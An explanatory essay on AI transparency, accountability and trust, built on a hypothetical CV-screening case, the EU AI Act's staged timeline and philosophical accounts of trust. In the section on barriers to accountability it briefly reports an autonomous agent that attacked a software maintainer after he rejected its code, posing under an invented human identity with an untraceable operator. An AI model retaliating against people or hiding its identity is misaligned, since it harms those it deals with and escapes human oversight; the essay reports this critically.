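# Transparency, accountability and trust in AI systems: from principles to enforceable requirements

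## What transparency and accountability each require

Transparency, accountability and trust appear in almost every official statement of principles for artificial intelligence. Transparency is the availability of relevant information about an AI system, how it was made and how it is used. Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can judge it and impose consequences. Trust is an attitude people hold towards something they rely on at some risk. The statements usually leave such words vague. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) give the example of the Montreal Declaration of 2018. Its drafters demand that AI respect people's autonomy, but they do not define autonomy or offer any means of enforcing the demand. Williams and colleagues, who are lawyers and computer scientists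 at four British universities, work out what each word would have to mean before anyone could enforce it.

Software can be fairly transparent by the standard of most AI principles even when nobody has to answer for its results, as a hypothetical case shows. A woman applies to an insurance company for a job as a claims handler. The insurer uses an outside vendor's software to score each CV from 0 to 100, and only applicants who score 70 or more reach a recruiter. She scores 64 and receives a form rejection email the same evening, but nobody tells her the score. The insurer discloses on its careers page that it uses the software, and the vendor has published a twelve-page description of the product's purpose, the kinds of data behind it, its average accuracy and its fairness tests. She suspects that two years away from work to look after her father counted against her, but after reading the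 whole description she still cannot tell whether they did. The insurer refers her to the vendor, the vendor replies that customers choose their own cut-off, and neither company does anything more. Assume, for now, that no law requires them to.

### From available information to an enforceable account

Williams and colleagues classify the usual concepts by when in a system's life each one applies and by who initiates the flow of information. With "push", the operator provides information unasked. With "pull", an outsider seeks the information and, if the arrangement works, can demand it. Push does not by itself imply a legal duty, though a particular law may add one.

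Transparency comes first, and it means providing information without waiting to be asked. Official bodies have used the word differently. The Royal Society meant openness and reproducibility in research, while the US Department of Defense meant openness that lowers the chance of miscalculation between states. These uses share the idea that people can readily find out that a system is in use and how it works. In 2019 the technology lawyers' association ITechLaw listed four items to disclose: the fact that an organisation uses AI in a decision, the purpose, the types of data, and meaningful information about the logic. Together, the insurer and the vendor disclose nearly all of this. Publishing the source code might not have helped the applicant much more. Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that disclosing source code is often unnecessary, because testers have other ways to learn how a program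 behaves, and often insufficient, because code can be too hard to analyse to show whether a process is fair.

Interpretability, or intelligibility, is still push, but it adds the requirement that people can understand what the operator has made available, which rules out incomprehensible technical detail. Specialists also use the term for a property of the model itself, how easily someone can follow cause and effect inside it. Models with only a handful of inputs have this property, and so do linear models, because a change in one input always shifts the result at the same rate. If the vendor's product were a points table that took off three points for every six months without a job, the applicant could calculate her score herself.

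Explainability requires the operator to select from the available information and give an account to a particular audience. Guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute (2020) distinguishes explanations of the process, meaning how an organisation designed and governs a system, from explanations of the outcome in one case. It lists six types of explanation, covering the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the likely impact. The vendor's document covers parts of the process, but the applicant wants the reasons for one outcome. Explainability therefore involves both push and pull, since the operator should offer an explanation without being asked and respond to requests for a more specific one.

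Unlike the other concepts, traceability is a procedure, and the others depend on it. It means keeping records of how people built and ran the system, which a lawyer would call evidence. It too has a push and a pull side, since someone must make a record before anyone else can obtain it. If the vendor did not log which version of its software scored the CV that evening, any later explanation of the score is a reconstruction.

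All of this leaves the operator to decide what to disclose, and an operator may disclose only a narrow selection. Norval, Cobbe and Singh proposed "reviewability" in 2021 to address this. A system and the organisation around it are reviewable if others can get the information they need to assess how the system works and whether it complies with the law. Reviewers choose what to request, so they could ask for the scores of every applicant with a career gap, which neither company would be likely to volunteer.

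Accountability is the last step and the basis of Williams and colleagues' central argument. They see little chance that transparency, interpretability or reviewability will have any practical effect unless someone has to answer for failing to provide them. The kind of accountability sought also determines what information the operator must provide and in what form. Williams and colleagues allow that openness has value of its own, citing the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, for whom being heard is part of being treated as a person and not a thing, even when it doesn't change the result. On that view, the applicant deserves reasons even if she would still not get the job.

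The argument is conceptual, and the article contains no data. An obvious objection is that companies publish plenty of things voluntarily, because customers expect it or because silence looks bad. Williams and colleagues can answer this, since they suggest adding accountability to the market, including consumers, to the list of forms. But the more they count as a consequence, the closer their thesis comes to being true by definition. The thesis is strongest where the people affected are not the customers, as with the applicant, who did not buy the software and cannot take her business elsewhere.

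### Actor, forum and consequence

The definition of accountability most often used in this field comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) needed a narrow concept to assess whether the European Union has accountability deficits. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a regulator, a customer, a parliament or a manager. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is bad.

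Williams and colleagues quote two other, similar definitions that differ on what triggers a sanction, which matters for AI. For the political scientist Andreas Schedler (1999), A is accountable to B when A must inform B about its actions or justify them, and is punished for misconduct. For Reuben Binns (2018), writing about algorithms, A may face a sanction if B finds its justification inadequate. The applicant would have to show that somebody did something wrong under Schedler's definition, but under Binns's it would be enough that the vendor cannot give a decent reason why a career gap should lower a claims handler's score.

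The accountability process has three steps, in which the actor informs the forum, the two debate, and the forum can impose consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all three in Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons extracted from their king in 1215. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a grievance to the king or his chief justice and claim immediate redress. The barons could back that claim with troops, because they had the right to enforce the charter "with all their might". Kun remarks that writers on AI tend to concentrate on the request for information and the reply, and often leave out the debate. He also adds a stage that most accounts omit, in which the developers change the system after the judgement. He sees punishment only as a tool for improving later conduct. He notes that the political scientist Staffan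 Lindberg would count a sanction as part of accountability only when it follows an actor's failure to answer or an inadequate answer.

The rejected applicant got part of the first step when two companies sent her general information. Both then stopped replying, so there was no debate, and neither faced any penalty for stopping.

### Six questions, answered twice

Bovens and his fellow editors of a 2014 handbook divided accountability into five questions: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, and why. Williams and colleagues add a sixth, how, and recommend starting with why, because the purpose shapes the other answers. The table applies the questions to the applicant's case, first to compensate her and then to improve how the companies screen people in future.

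| Question | To compensate the applicant | To improve later screening |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | To make good the loss of a fair chance at the job | To reduce wrongful rejections |
| How? | A claim in court | Regular inspections, with a power to order changes |
| Who? | The insurer, and the vendor if its software helped cause the loss | The people at both companies who test the software and set the cut-off |
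| To whom? | The applicant, before a judge | A regulator acting for all applicants |
| For what? | One score and one rejection | The routine for testing, adjusting and correcting the software |
| By which standard? | Discrimination or negligence law | Good testing practice and agreed limits on error |

The two columns call for different disclosures. To claim compensation, the applicant needs her own file: the CV as the software read it, the score, the version in use that day, the cut-off, whether a recruiter ever looked at her application, and how she compared with the people who got through. She would get most of this from the companies through the court's disclosure rules. The burden of proof then matters a great deal, because a missing log hurts the applicant if she has to prove that her career gap kept her from getting the interview, but hurts the insurer if it has to justify the rejection.

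A regulator who wants better screening could work without her file, using rejection rates across groups of applicants, the tests that led the insurer to settle on 70, the past year's complaints and what the vendor changed after each. If those figures showed that the software rejects people with career gaps twice as often as equally qualified people without them, the regulator would have ample reason to order a change, but the figures would not prove that this applicant lost an interview because of her gap. She might win her case with her complete file, but it could leave the regulator unable to tell whether her result was unusual. If the companies are told only to "be transparent", they cannot know which set of documents to prepare.

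Williams and colleagues regard ranking the purposes of accountability as a moral and political choice and do not attempt it, but they warn against pursuing every purpose without distinction. Jonathan Koppell called this failing "multiple accountabilities disorder" after studying ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. An organisation that has not decided which kind of accountability it is under may follow the wrong kind, like a judge who takes orders, or try to meet every kind and satisfy nobody.

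### Why seeing a system is not enough

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) distinguish seeing a system from knowing how it works and being able to govern it. People sometimes mistake the first for the other two, which makes publication look like a solution. The article sets out ten limitations of the transparency ideal. In the screening case, the applicant can see the twelve pages, but they don't contain what she would need to know why she failed. To get the cut-off or the scoring changed, she would need authority over one of the companies. Having the entire model would not give her that authority, and would probably do little to help her understand why she failed.

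In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. The first is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that no single one seems to have caused the harm. The second is that people accept bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. The third is that people can use the computer as a scapegoat. The fourth is that software producers claim ownership of their product but disclaim liability for it, which leaves their licensees to account for the harm, though they are often the least able to do so. The insurer's case could involve all four without anybody acting in bad faith. The vendor may have built on another firm's language model, its engineers may regard a few misread CVs as normal, the insurer may blame "the system" in its rejection email, and the licence contract may shift the risk to the insurer. Nicholas Diakopoulos,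 who studies algorithms as a subject for journalists, adds trade secrets, unenforced accountability rules and standards that companies learn to game.

In these conditions, blame sometimes falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, a human with little control over events takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The insurer's recruiter could end up in this position. She receives a ranked list of thirty names, has an afternoon to go through it, and never sees anyone who scored below 70. If a newspaper reported the story, the insurer could say that a member of staff had failed to review the applications properly. That would look like accountability, because a named person would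 be penalised, but the scoring would not change.

Williams and colleagues think better use of their concepts can reduce most of these problems. Transparency and explanation help with the problems of many hands and scapegoating, and assigning liability more accurately would keep the recruiter out of the crumple zone. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are less hopeful in *No One to Blame*. They coded 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals and identified 20 conditions that, they argue, can make accountability impossible rather than just difficult. In their view, accountability requires someone who can justify conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences. Nobody can imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. They found 17 of the 20 conditions in the case of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. In the incident they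 examined, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project on its own initiative after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be traced.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues hold that no effort can achieve accountability while a given arrangement of people, systems and institutions persists, but they accept that changing the arrangement may make it possible. Requiring every agent to have a registered operator would be such a change, and would fit the 2022 scheme. Their argument is strongest for agents operating freely on the internet. An insurer and a software vendor have addresses, directors and bank accounts, so in hiring there is nearly always someone who could answer for a decision if the rules required it.

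### The missing step is the consequence

Much of the writing from 2025 and 2026 places the weakness in accountability at the last stage, after the information has been received. Kun argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. He contrasts AI companies with makers of Wi-Fi equipment, who submit to testing because nobody would buy a hotspot that works with only some devices, and with carmakers, whose vehicles must pass inspections required by law. In his view, neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. His chapter supports this argument with examples but does not measure how often sanctions occur.

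There is a good deal of evidence about how often AI systems go wrong, but hardly anyone seems to have measured what happens afterwards. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of applications that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They describe transparency without accountability as "publication without consequence". They found that researchers mostly argue for accountability mechanisms and seldom test them. Technical researchers measure errors and bias, but governance researchers don't measure human oversight or redress, meaning the correction or compensation that a wronged person can obtain.

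Two themes in the industry interviews that Nguyen and colleagues analysed did not appear in the academic papers. One was the flat assertion that certain actors cannot be sanctioned. The other was that some practitioners did not know the accountability standards for their field or had never encountered them. The researchers recruited the 27 interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and one researcher coded all the transcripts, though the others reviewed the codes. With these limits, the interviews can show that some professionals do not expect consequences, but not how common that attitude is.

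Records alone do not close the gap. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an analysis of control over the most advanced AI, distinguishes answerability, which a record provides, from accountability, which begins only when the explanation can lead to correction, remedy, institutional change or, where warranted, a sanction. An organisation can also fail more subtly, by logging an objection after it has already decided. If an engineer at the vendor warned about career gaps and a manager filed the warning a week after launch, the file would prove that somebody heard the warning, but not that it could have stopped the launch.

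Even official documents that provide for consequences may tie them to something other than a wrong answer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) compares British and EU documents on AI in public services. The British ones mention disciplinary action at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, and possible legal action under equality law. Both apply when a particular duty is breached, and an incorrect output brings no automatic penalty. The public records that British bodies keep of their algorithms name an accountable role rather than an individual. EU law provides for fines, but each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities.

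It also matters who receives the information, because most individuals cannot impose consequences. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis on three EU laws, concludes that individuals' transparency rights remain relevant but cannot deliver trustworthy AI by themselves. Enforcement depends on transparency towards oversight bodies. The laws now give those bodies extensive access, but Söderlund doubts this will be enough unless they also have money, independence from politics and industry, and the will to act.

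Some evidence suggests that publicity can work without formal sanctions. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* audit tested commercial programs that classify faces and found that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the companies named in the first audit had cut those errors substantially, while a company it had not named had not. The comparison covers too few companies to rule out other causes, but it suggests that publication had an effect where it was specific, came from outside and harmed a firm by linking its name to a poor result. The vendor's twelve pages do none of that. This does not mean that harsher penalties are always better. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that the right mix depends on the setting, and that careful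 selection of people and justified trust can sometimes replace part of the need for sanctions.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive attempt so far to attach consequences to duties of this kind. It divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the applicant's case took place in the EU, the vendor would be the provider and the insurer the deployer. The applicant would be a person affected by the system, with neither role.

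The Act places its heaviest duties, including logging, on high-risk systems. A system can fall into this category under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, or Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including recruitment. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example, because such systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. In a worked example, the Commission treats software that searches CVs and draws up a shortlist as high-risk because it materially influences who gets selected. The insurer's software would almost certainly qualify as high-risk.

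General-purpose AI models are a separate category with separate duties. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. If the vendor built its screening software on another company's general-purpose model, that third company has its own obligations.

The Act applies in stages, and an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed several of the dates. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, records its publication on 24 July 2026 and its entry into force three days later. The main dates now, following the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

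| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions; rules on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties of Article 50; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for older generators of synthetic content to comply with Article 50(2) |
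| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

Work from before the amendment, and some from after it, gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, as Chaturvedi and colleagues do. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that technical standards and national supervision arrangements were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. After the amendment, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed Italy and Ireland among the countries with market surveillance authorities in place. Several others had yet to appoint the authorities they need, so their accountability forum is still incomplete.

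Where a forum does exist, it can compel disclosure. The European Union's amending text makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give access to a system and explain it. It can also impose fines, and it must publish its decisions with the names of the parties. National authorities supervise most other systems, and would supervise the insurer's software if the vendor had built it on another developer's model.

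The high-risk rules are unlikely to help the applicant soon, because they do not bind the vendor or the insurer before December 2027. Even then, under the amended Article 111, they will cover a high-risk system already on the market or in service only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private insurer that keeps its existing screening software unchanged could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

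## Trust and trustworthiness

Article 1 of the AI Act lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the law's purposes. *Beyond trustworthy AI*, a commentary on the Act, points out that the text sets no explicit goal for people's trust. Trust is the attitude of a person who relies on another party, and trustworthiness consists of the qualities in that party that would justify the attitude.

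Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. The insurer's recruiter may trust the vendor's scores completely while the software marks people down for career gaps that have no bearing on the job. If the software ignores career gaps, the rejected applicant's suspicion is understandable but mistaken. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives a real example of each error. Investors, including professionals, handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly thought it more dangerous than measles, and so exposed children to the disease.

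Trust in an AI system can be misplaced because it depends on more than the system's quality. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) lists the user's expertise, personality and culture, and the difficulty of the task, among the influences on trust in AI and other automation. Too much trust leads people to follow wrong outputs, and too little leads them to ignore correct ones. The usual remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is for the task. Peters and Visser add that making users more willing to rely on AI only stops them from ignoring correct outputs. To avoid following wrong ones, users need to recognise reasons not to rely on the system, which requires what Peters and Visser call healthy distrust.

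People can reasonably distrust something that is trustworthy. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, note that groups with a history of suffering discrimination may have good reason to doubt credentials that others accept. If earlier screening tools treated carers badly, an applicant who is a carer would be rash to accept a vendor's fairness tests without question, even if the tests are sound.

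### Why well-placed trust is the better aim

O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that a sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, which may mean less trust overall. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if the other party deserves it, and misplaced trust benefits swindlers. She therefore thought governments and companies were wrong to seek more trust for its own sake, as they often do. Her later lecture on audit developed the argument.

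Opinion polls cannot show whether people trust those who deserve it. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to a whole profession. Someone deciding whether to rely on a doctor needs a judgement about that doctor and that treatment, and may well trust a GP to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. A good judgement has to take account of the evidence, but people can answer a pollster correctly by reporting an attitude that has no evidence behind it. The number of people who trust something also doesn't show whether it deserves their trust. O'Neill rejects, for example, the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

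Trustworthiness is harder to assess, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. People can judge neighbours and shopkeepers through repeated dealings and a few questions. To judge distant institutions and specialist knowledge, they need indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Audits, inspections, professional qualifications and registers of interests can supply it. O'Neill argues that such systems of accountability give people an incentive to behave well, by penalising bad conduct, and give non-experts evidence that helps them decide whom to trust.

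An accountability system may fail to support trustworthy work, or fail to give the public good evidence of it. School league tables in Britain gave schools a reason to pick easier exams, which worked against good teaching. They were also weak evidence for parents, because they treated a grade in one subject as equal to the same grade in any other. Even when a doctor is entirely trustworthy, a medical consent form is too complicated for the patient to learn this from it, and the patient may trust the doctor less than after a short, honest explanation. O'Neill rejects the solution of giving experts the technical detail and everybody else something friendlier, calling it "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

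O'Neill also doubts that publication in itself builds trust. She argues that deception destroys trust but secrecy often does not, since people trust their relatives and doctors without seeing their bank statements. Publication can even encourage evasion. For example, a head teacher who expects a reference to become public may write a bland one. It helps to be able to trace a claim to its source and run some checks on whoever made it, which the applicant could not do with the vendor's twelve pages. O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which institutions give an account of their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it. According to the University of Cambridge's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her influence, the Leveson Inquiry into the British press endorsed her view that the public has an interest in being able to assess the evidence behind a newspaper's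 claims.

### Falling trust and growing accountability

O'Neill supports her argument by observing that institutions spent twenty or thirty years building up accountability to improve trustworthiness and, through it, trust. Over the same period, polls in Britain and elsewhere generally reported that trust was falling. In 2009 she called this one of the most startling facts in the field, and suggested that anyone who saw such a pattern elsewhere would suspect that the remedy was wrong.

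The pattern is only a correlation, and other explanations fit it. A scandal such as the collapse of Enron can make people trust auditors less and also prompt legislators to impose new rules. Falling trust may itself create the demand for audits. Nobody knows how far trust would have fallen without audits. A proper test would compare professions or regions that adopted a new audit regime early with similar ones that adopted it late, but O'Neill was astonished at how little systematic research anyone had done. Laux and colleagues cite a more specific case from her work, which is closer to a test but still lacks a comparison. In that case, annual reports to the UK Parliament on animal experiments seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

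O'Neill's own arguments further weaken the observation that trust has fallen as accountability has grown. In the Reith Lectures she doubted that trust had fallen, because people who tell pollsters that they distrust the police and hospital consultants still call the police when there is trouble and complain when their operation is late. If polls are poor evidence of how much people trust, they are also poor evidence that accountability has reduced trust. By her standard, a fall in trust could even be good news, because an audit that exposes a bad company ought to lower trust in that company. The observation still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that the record does not back up promises that more accountability will restore trust.

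### What trust adds to reliance

O'Neill asks when people should trust, and largely leaves aside what trust is. Most philosophers regard trust as a kind of reliance with something added. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, summarise a survey by the philosopher Carolyn McLeod, who finds three common requirements: the person who trusts must be open to betrayal, and must count on both the other's competence and their willingness to act. Philosophers disagree mainly about where that willingness has to come from.

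Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. People rely on a stool to hold their weight and may be hurt and annoyed if it collapses, but they are betrayed when a friend passes on a secret, because they were depending on the friend's goodwill. The political scientist Russell Hardin replaced goodwill with what he called encapsulated interest. On his account, I trust you in some matter if I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests into account, typically because you want our relationship to continue. A mechanic who services a taxi firm's cars need not like the owner, as long as he wants to keep the contract and so makes the owner's interest in safe brakes part of his own. Having the same interests is not enough, since two passengers may both want their bus to be on time without either thinking about the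 other.

An example from the philosopher Nancy Potter shows why the choice between these accounts matters for regulation. A sexist employer treats his female staff decently, but only because he fears legal penalties. On Baier's view, they can rely on him and he could disappoint them, but they have no reason to trust him. Hardin's view is less strict, and Laux and colleagues cite him for the idea that contracts and audits backed by sanctions can enforce trustworthiness. The law can use fines to give a vendor a reason to treat job applicants fairly, but it cannot create goodwill. If trust requires goodwill, legal accountability can at best produce companies that people can rely on, though that might be enough for a job applicant.

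Checking may also make trust unnecessary. O'Neill holds that people do not need to trust where they have guarantees or proof. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) argue similarly that people who ask for transparency in AI are asking for more control, and that the more control they have, the less trust they need. A recruiter who could verify every score would not need to trust the software. On this view, transparency may be better at managing a lack of trust than at creating trust.

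### Whether anyone can trust a machine

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines that called for trust in AI technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) replies that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. For Ryan, someone who trusts another is confident that the other will do something, thinks the other competent to do it, is vulnerable if it goes wrong, could be betrayed, and believes that the other has the right kind of motive. That motive may be goodwill, as Baier thought, or a sense of obligation to the person who trusts.

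AI can meet trust's conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but Ryan argues that it fails those of motive and betrayal. It cannot be moved by someone's dependence on it, so it cannot act from goodwill. No one can hold it responsible, so it cannot honour or break a commitment. People can only predict its behaviour from past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. He borrows a story from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines his robot chauffeur refusing to drive through a red light when his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no other choice.

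Some critics worry mainly about who gets the blame. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Ryan quotes, writes that AI "is not a thing to be trusted" and describes it as a set of techniques for developing software. She argues that holding the product responsible for what its designers built it to do means disowning responsibility for the design. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense and said that industry would use the phrase for ethics washing.

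Others defend the idea of trust in machines. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that people can have "quasi-trust" in a machine that appears to them as a social partner, whatever is going on inside it. Ryan answers that this is just misplaced trust, and he has a point, since feeling trust in a machine does not show that the machine merits it.

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a reply that Ryan would find harder to dismiss. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which goodwill strengthens but is not necessary for. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it has acquired through a history of successful performance. This account keeps reliability distinct from trustworthiness. Screening software that always rejected carers would be very reliable, but it would not be doing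 what it is for. The weakness is that this sense of "obligation" is thin, since a stopped clock also fails in its function but nobody expects it to account for the failure.

The two sides disagree more about what the word "trust" should imply than about machines. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and today's general-purpose models can do far more. However, greater ability does not answer his objections, which concern feelings and responsibility.

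### Trust in the company behind the system

If AI is not a proper object of trust, people who say they trust it must mean something else. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats such talk as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use the technology. Accuracy figures are then only part of the evidence, and the recruiter would also need to know whether the vendor admits its mistakes, tests each update before release, and would pay for harm it caused. A company also fits the definitions much better than software does, because it has duties, others can blame it, and it can answer to a forum.

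Philosophers disagree over whether an organisation can itself have goodwill, or whether trust in it is trust in the people who work there. Tavani and Jeff Buechner argue that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines. They point out that an airline passenger can resent the airline for bad service without resenting any member of staff. Ryan objects that if the passenger's attitude is directed at the airline as a whole, it gives no reason to single out one component, such as the airline's software, as something to trust.

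Duenser and Douglas describe a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. This helps explain why people use products from companies they distrust. They may think the product works, have confidence in the regulations, or have no alternative. The applicant had no alternative, so sending in her CV does not show whether she trusted the system. Usage figures are therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, especially in hiring, welfare or policing.

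A company cannot gain trust just by asking for it. Baier observed that most people cannot accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will, because they either trust the speaker already or want to know why they should. *Before and beyond trust* cites care.data, an English scheme for pooling patients' medical records, as a case where such requests were counterproductive. People who doubt that they have good reasons to trust somebody back away from arrangements that would make them dependent on that party.

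### Trust in a named contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in an AI model precisely enough to test. It sets aside trust in the developer as a matter between people. The paper keeps the word "trust" because users attribute intentions to AI, even if AI has none. Duenser and Douglas warn that attributing intentions to a system can make it look like a moral agent and so hide its developers' responsibility, but the paper's definitions do not depend on users doing this.

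The definitions involve a person H, a model M and a contract C, which is any behaviour that somebody expects of the model, whether or not anyone has written it down:

- M is *trustworthy* to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H *trusts* M to C if H perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H's trust is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness to C causes it, so that a change in M's capability could change H's trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.

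The contract specifies what a person trusts the system to do. "I trust the software" might mean that it is accurate, that it treats men and women alike, or that it keeps CVs private, and each claim needs its own evidence. The contract can also be narrower than overall accuracy. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation showed that the model is usually right about one type of case and usually wrong about another, a user could sensibly trust it on the first type.

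Trust requires the user to be vulnerable, so experiments that ask people whether they trust a model with a trivial task, where nothing bad can happen to them, do not measure trust.

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. It is intrinsic when a user understands how the model actually reasons and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic when it rests on the model's behaviour, such as test results or a track record. The user is then trusting the evaluation, which has to use cases like those she will meet later.

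Suppose two recruiters use screening software whose contract states that nine in ten people who score 70 or more can do the job (the figures are invented). Both recruiters believe this, and it is true. The first believes it because the software has a polished dashboard with reassuring green bars. The second believes it because she checks how every new employee is doing after six months. Then the vendor issues an update that makes the software worse but leaves the dashboard unchanged.

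| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers who can do the job | 90% | 60% |
| First recruiter's estimate | 90% | 90% |
| Second recruiter's estimate | 90% | 65%, once the six-month checks come in |

Before the update, the first recruiter's trust was high and exactly right, so a survey comparing her estimate with the facts would have found nothing wrong. Her trust was still unwarranted, because it came from the dashboard rather than the software's performance. It would have remained unwarranted even if the vendor had never issued the update and the software had gone on meeting her expectations for years. The danger is real. Jacovi and Miller cite a study of a medical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy.

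The second recruiter's trust is warranted, but only for this contract. She never meets the people who scored below 70, so she cannot tell from her checks how many of them could have done the job. The checks give her no warrant for trusting the software to treat career gaps fairly.

Philosophers call trust "well-grounded" if it matches the other party's actual trustworthiness and "justified" if it rests on good evidence, as Baltes and colleagues explain. The first recruiter's trust was well-grounded but unjustified. A manager deceived by convincing forged test reports would have justified trust that is not well-grounded.

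Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Researchers measure users' trust, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The experiment improves on the definition, which requires only that some change in capability could affect trust. Almost all trust meets that requirement, because a severe enough failure would shake almost anyone. Even the first recruiter would notice if the software began to recommend people who could not read. It therefore makes more sense to treat warrant as a matter of degree.

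The same reasoning applies to published documents. If a recruiter trusts the software because the vendor reports high accuracy, her trust is warranted only to the extent that the vendor would have reported a lower figure for a worse product.

### Acceptable risk in the AI Act

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. A 2020 Commission white paper had named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI, so the proposal aimed both to address the technology's risks and to encourage its uptake. It banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required that any risks remaining in a high-risk system be "acceptable". A high-risk system had to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it went on the market, and the proposal presented this check as the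 way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

Laux and colleagues object mainly that the Commission's proposal left value judgements about what is acceptable mostly to developers, who want to sell the product. For many high-risk systems, developers could do the assessment themselves instead of hiring an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people about whom a system makes decisions, though the Commission presumably wanted their trust. Laux and colleagues also argue that a label issued before a product reaches the market cannot settle whether it is trustworthy, because institutions must maintain trustworthiness through continued controls, communication and accountability.

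People who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but research has not established which causes the other. If trust leads to acceptance, the AI Act can succeed only if people already trust it and those who enforce it. If acceptance leads to trust, much will depend on how AI performs and on people's general attitude to it. Laux and colleagues searched for research on trust in public-sector AI and narrowed 541 papers to 71. None of the 33 empirical studies among them had EU citizens as participants, so the Commission had little evidence about the public it hoped to persuade.

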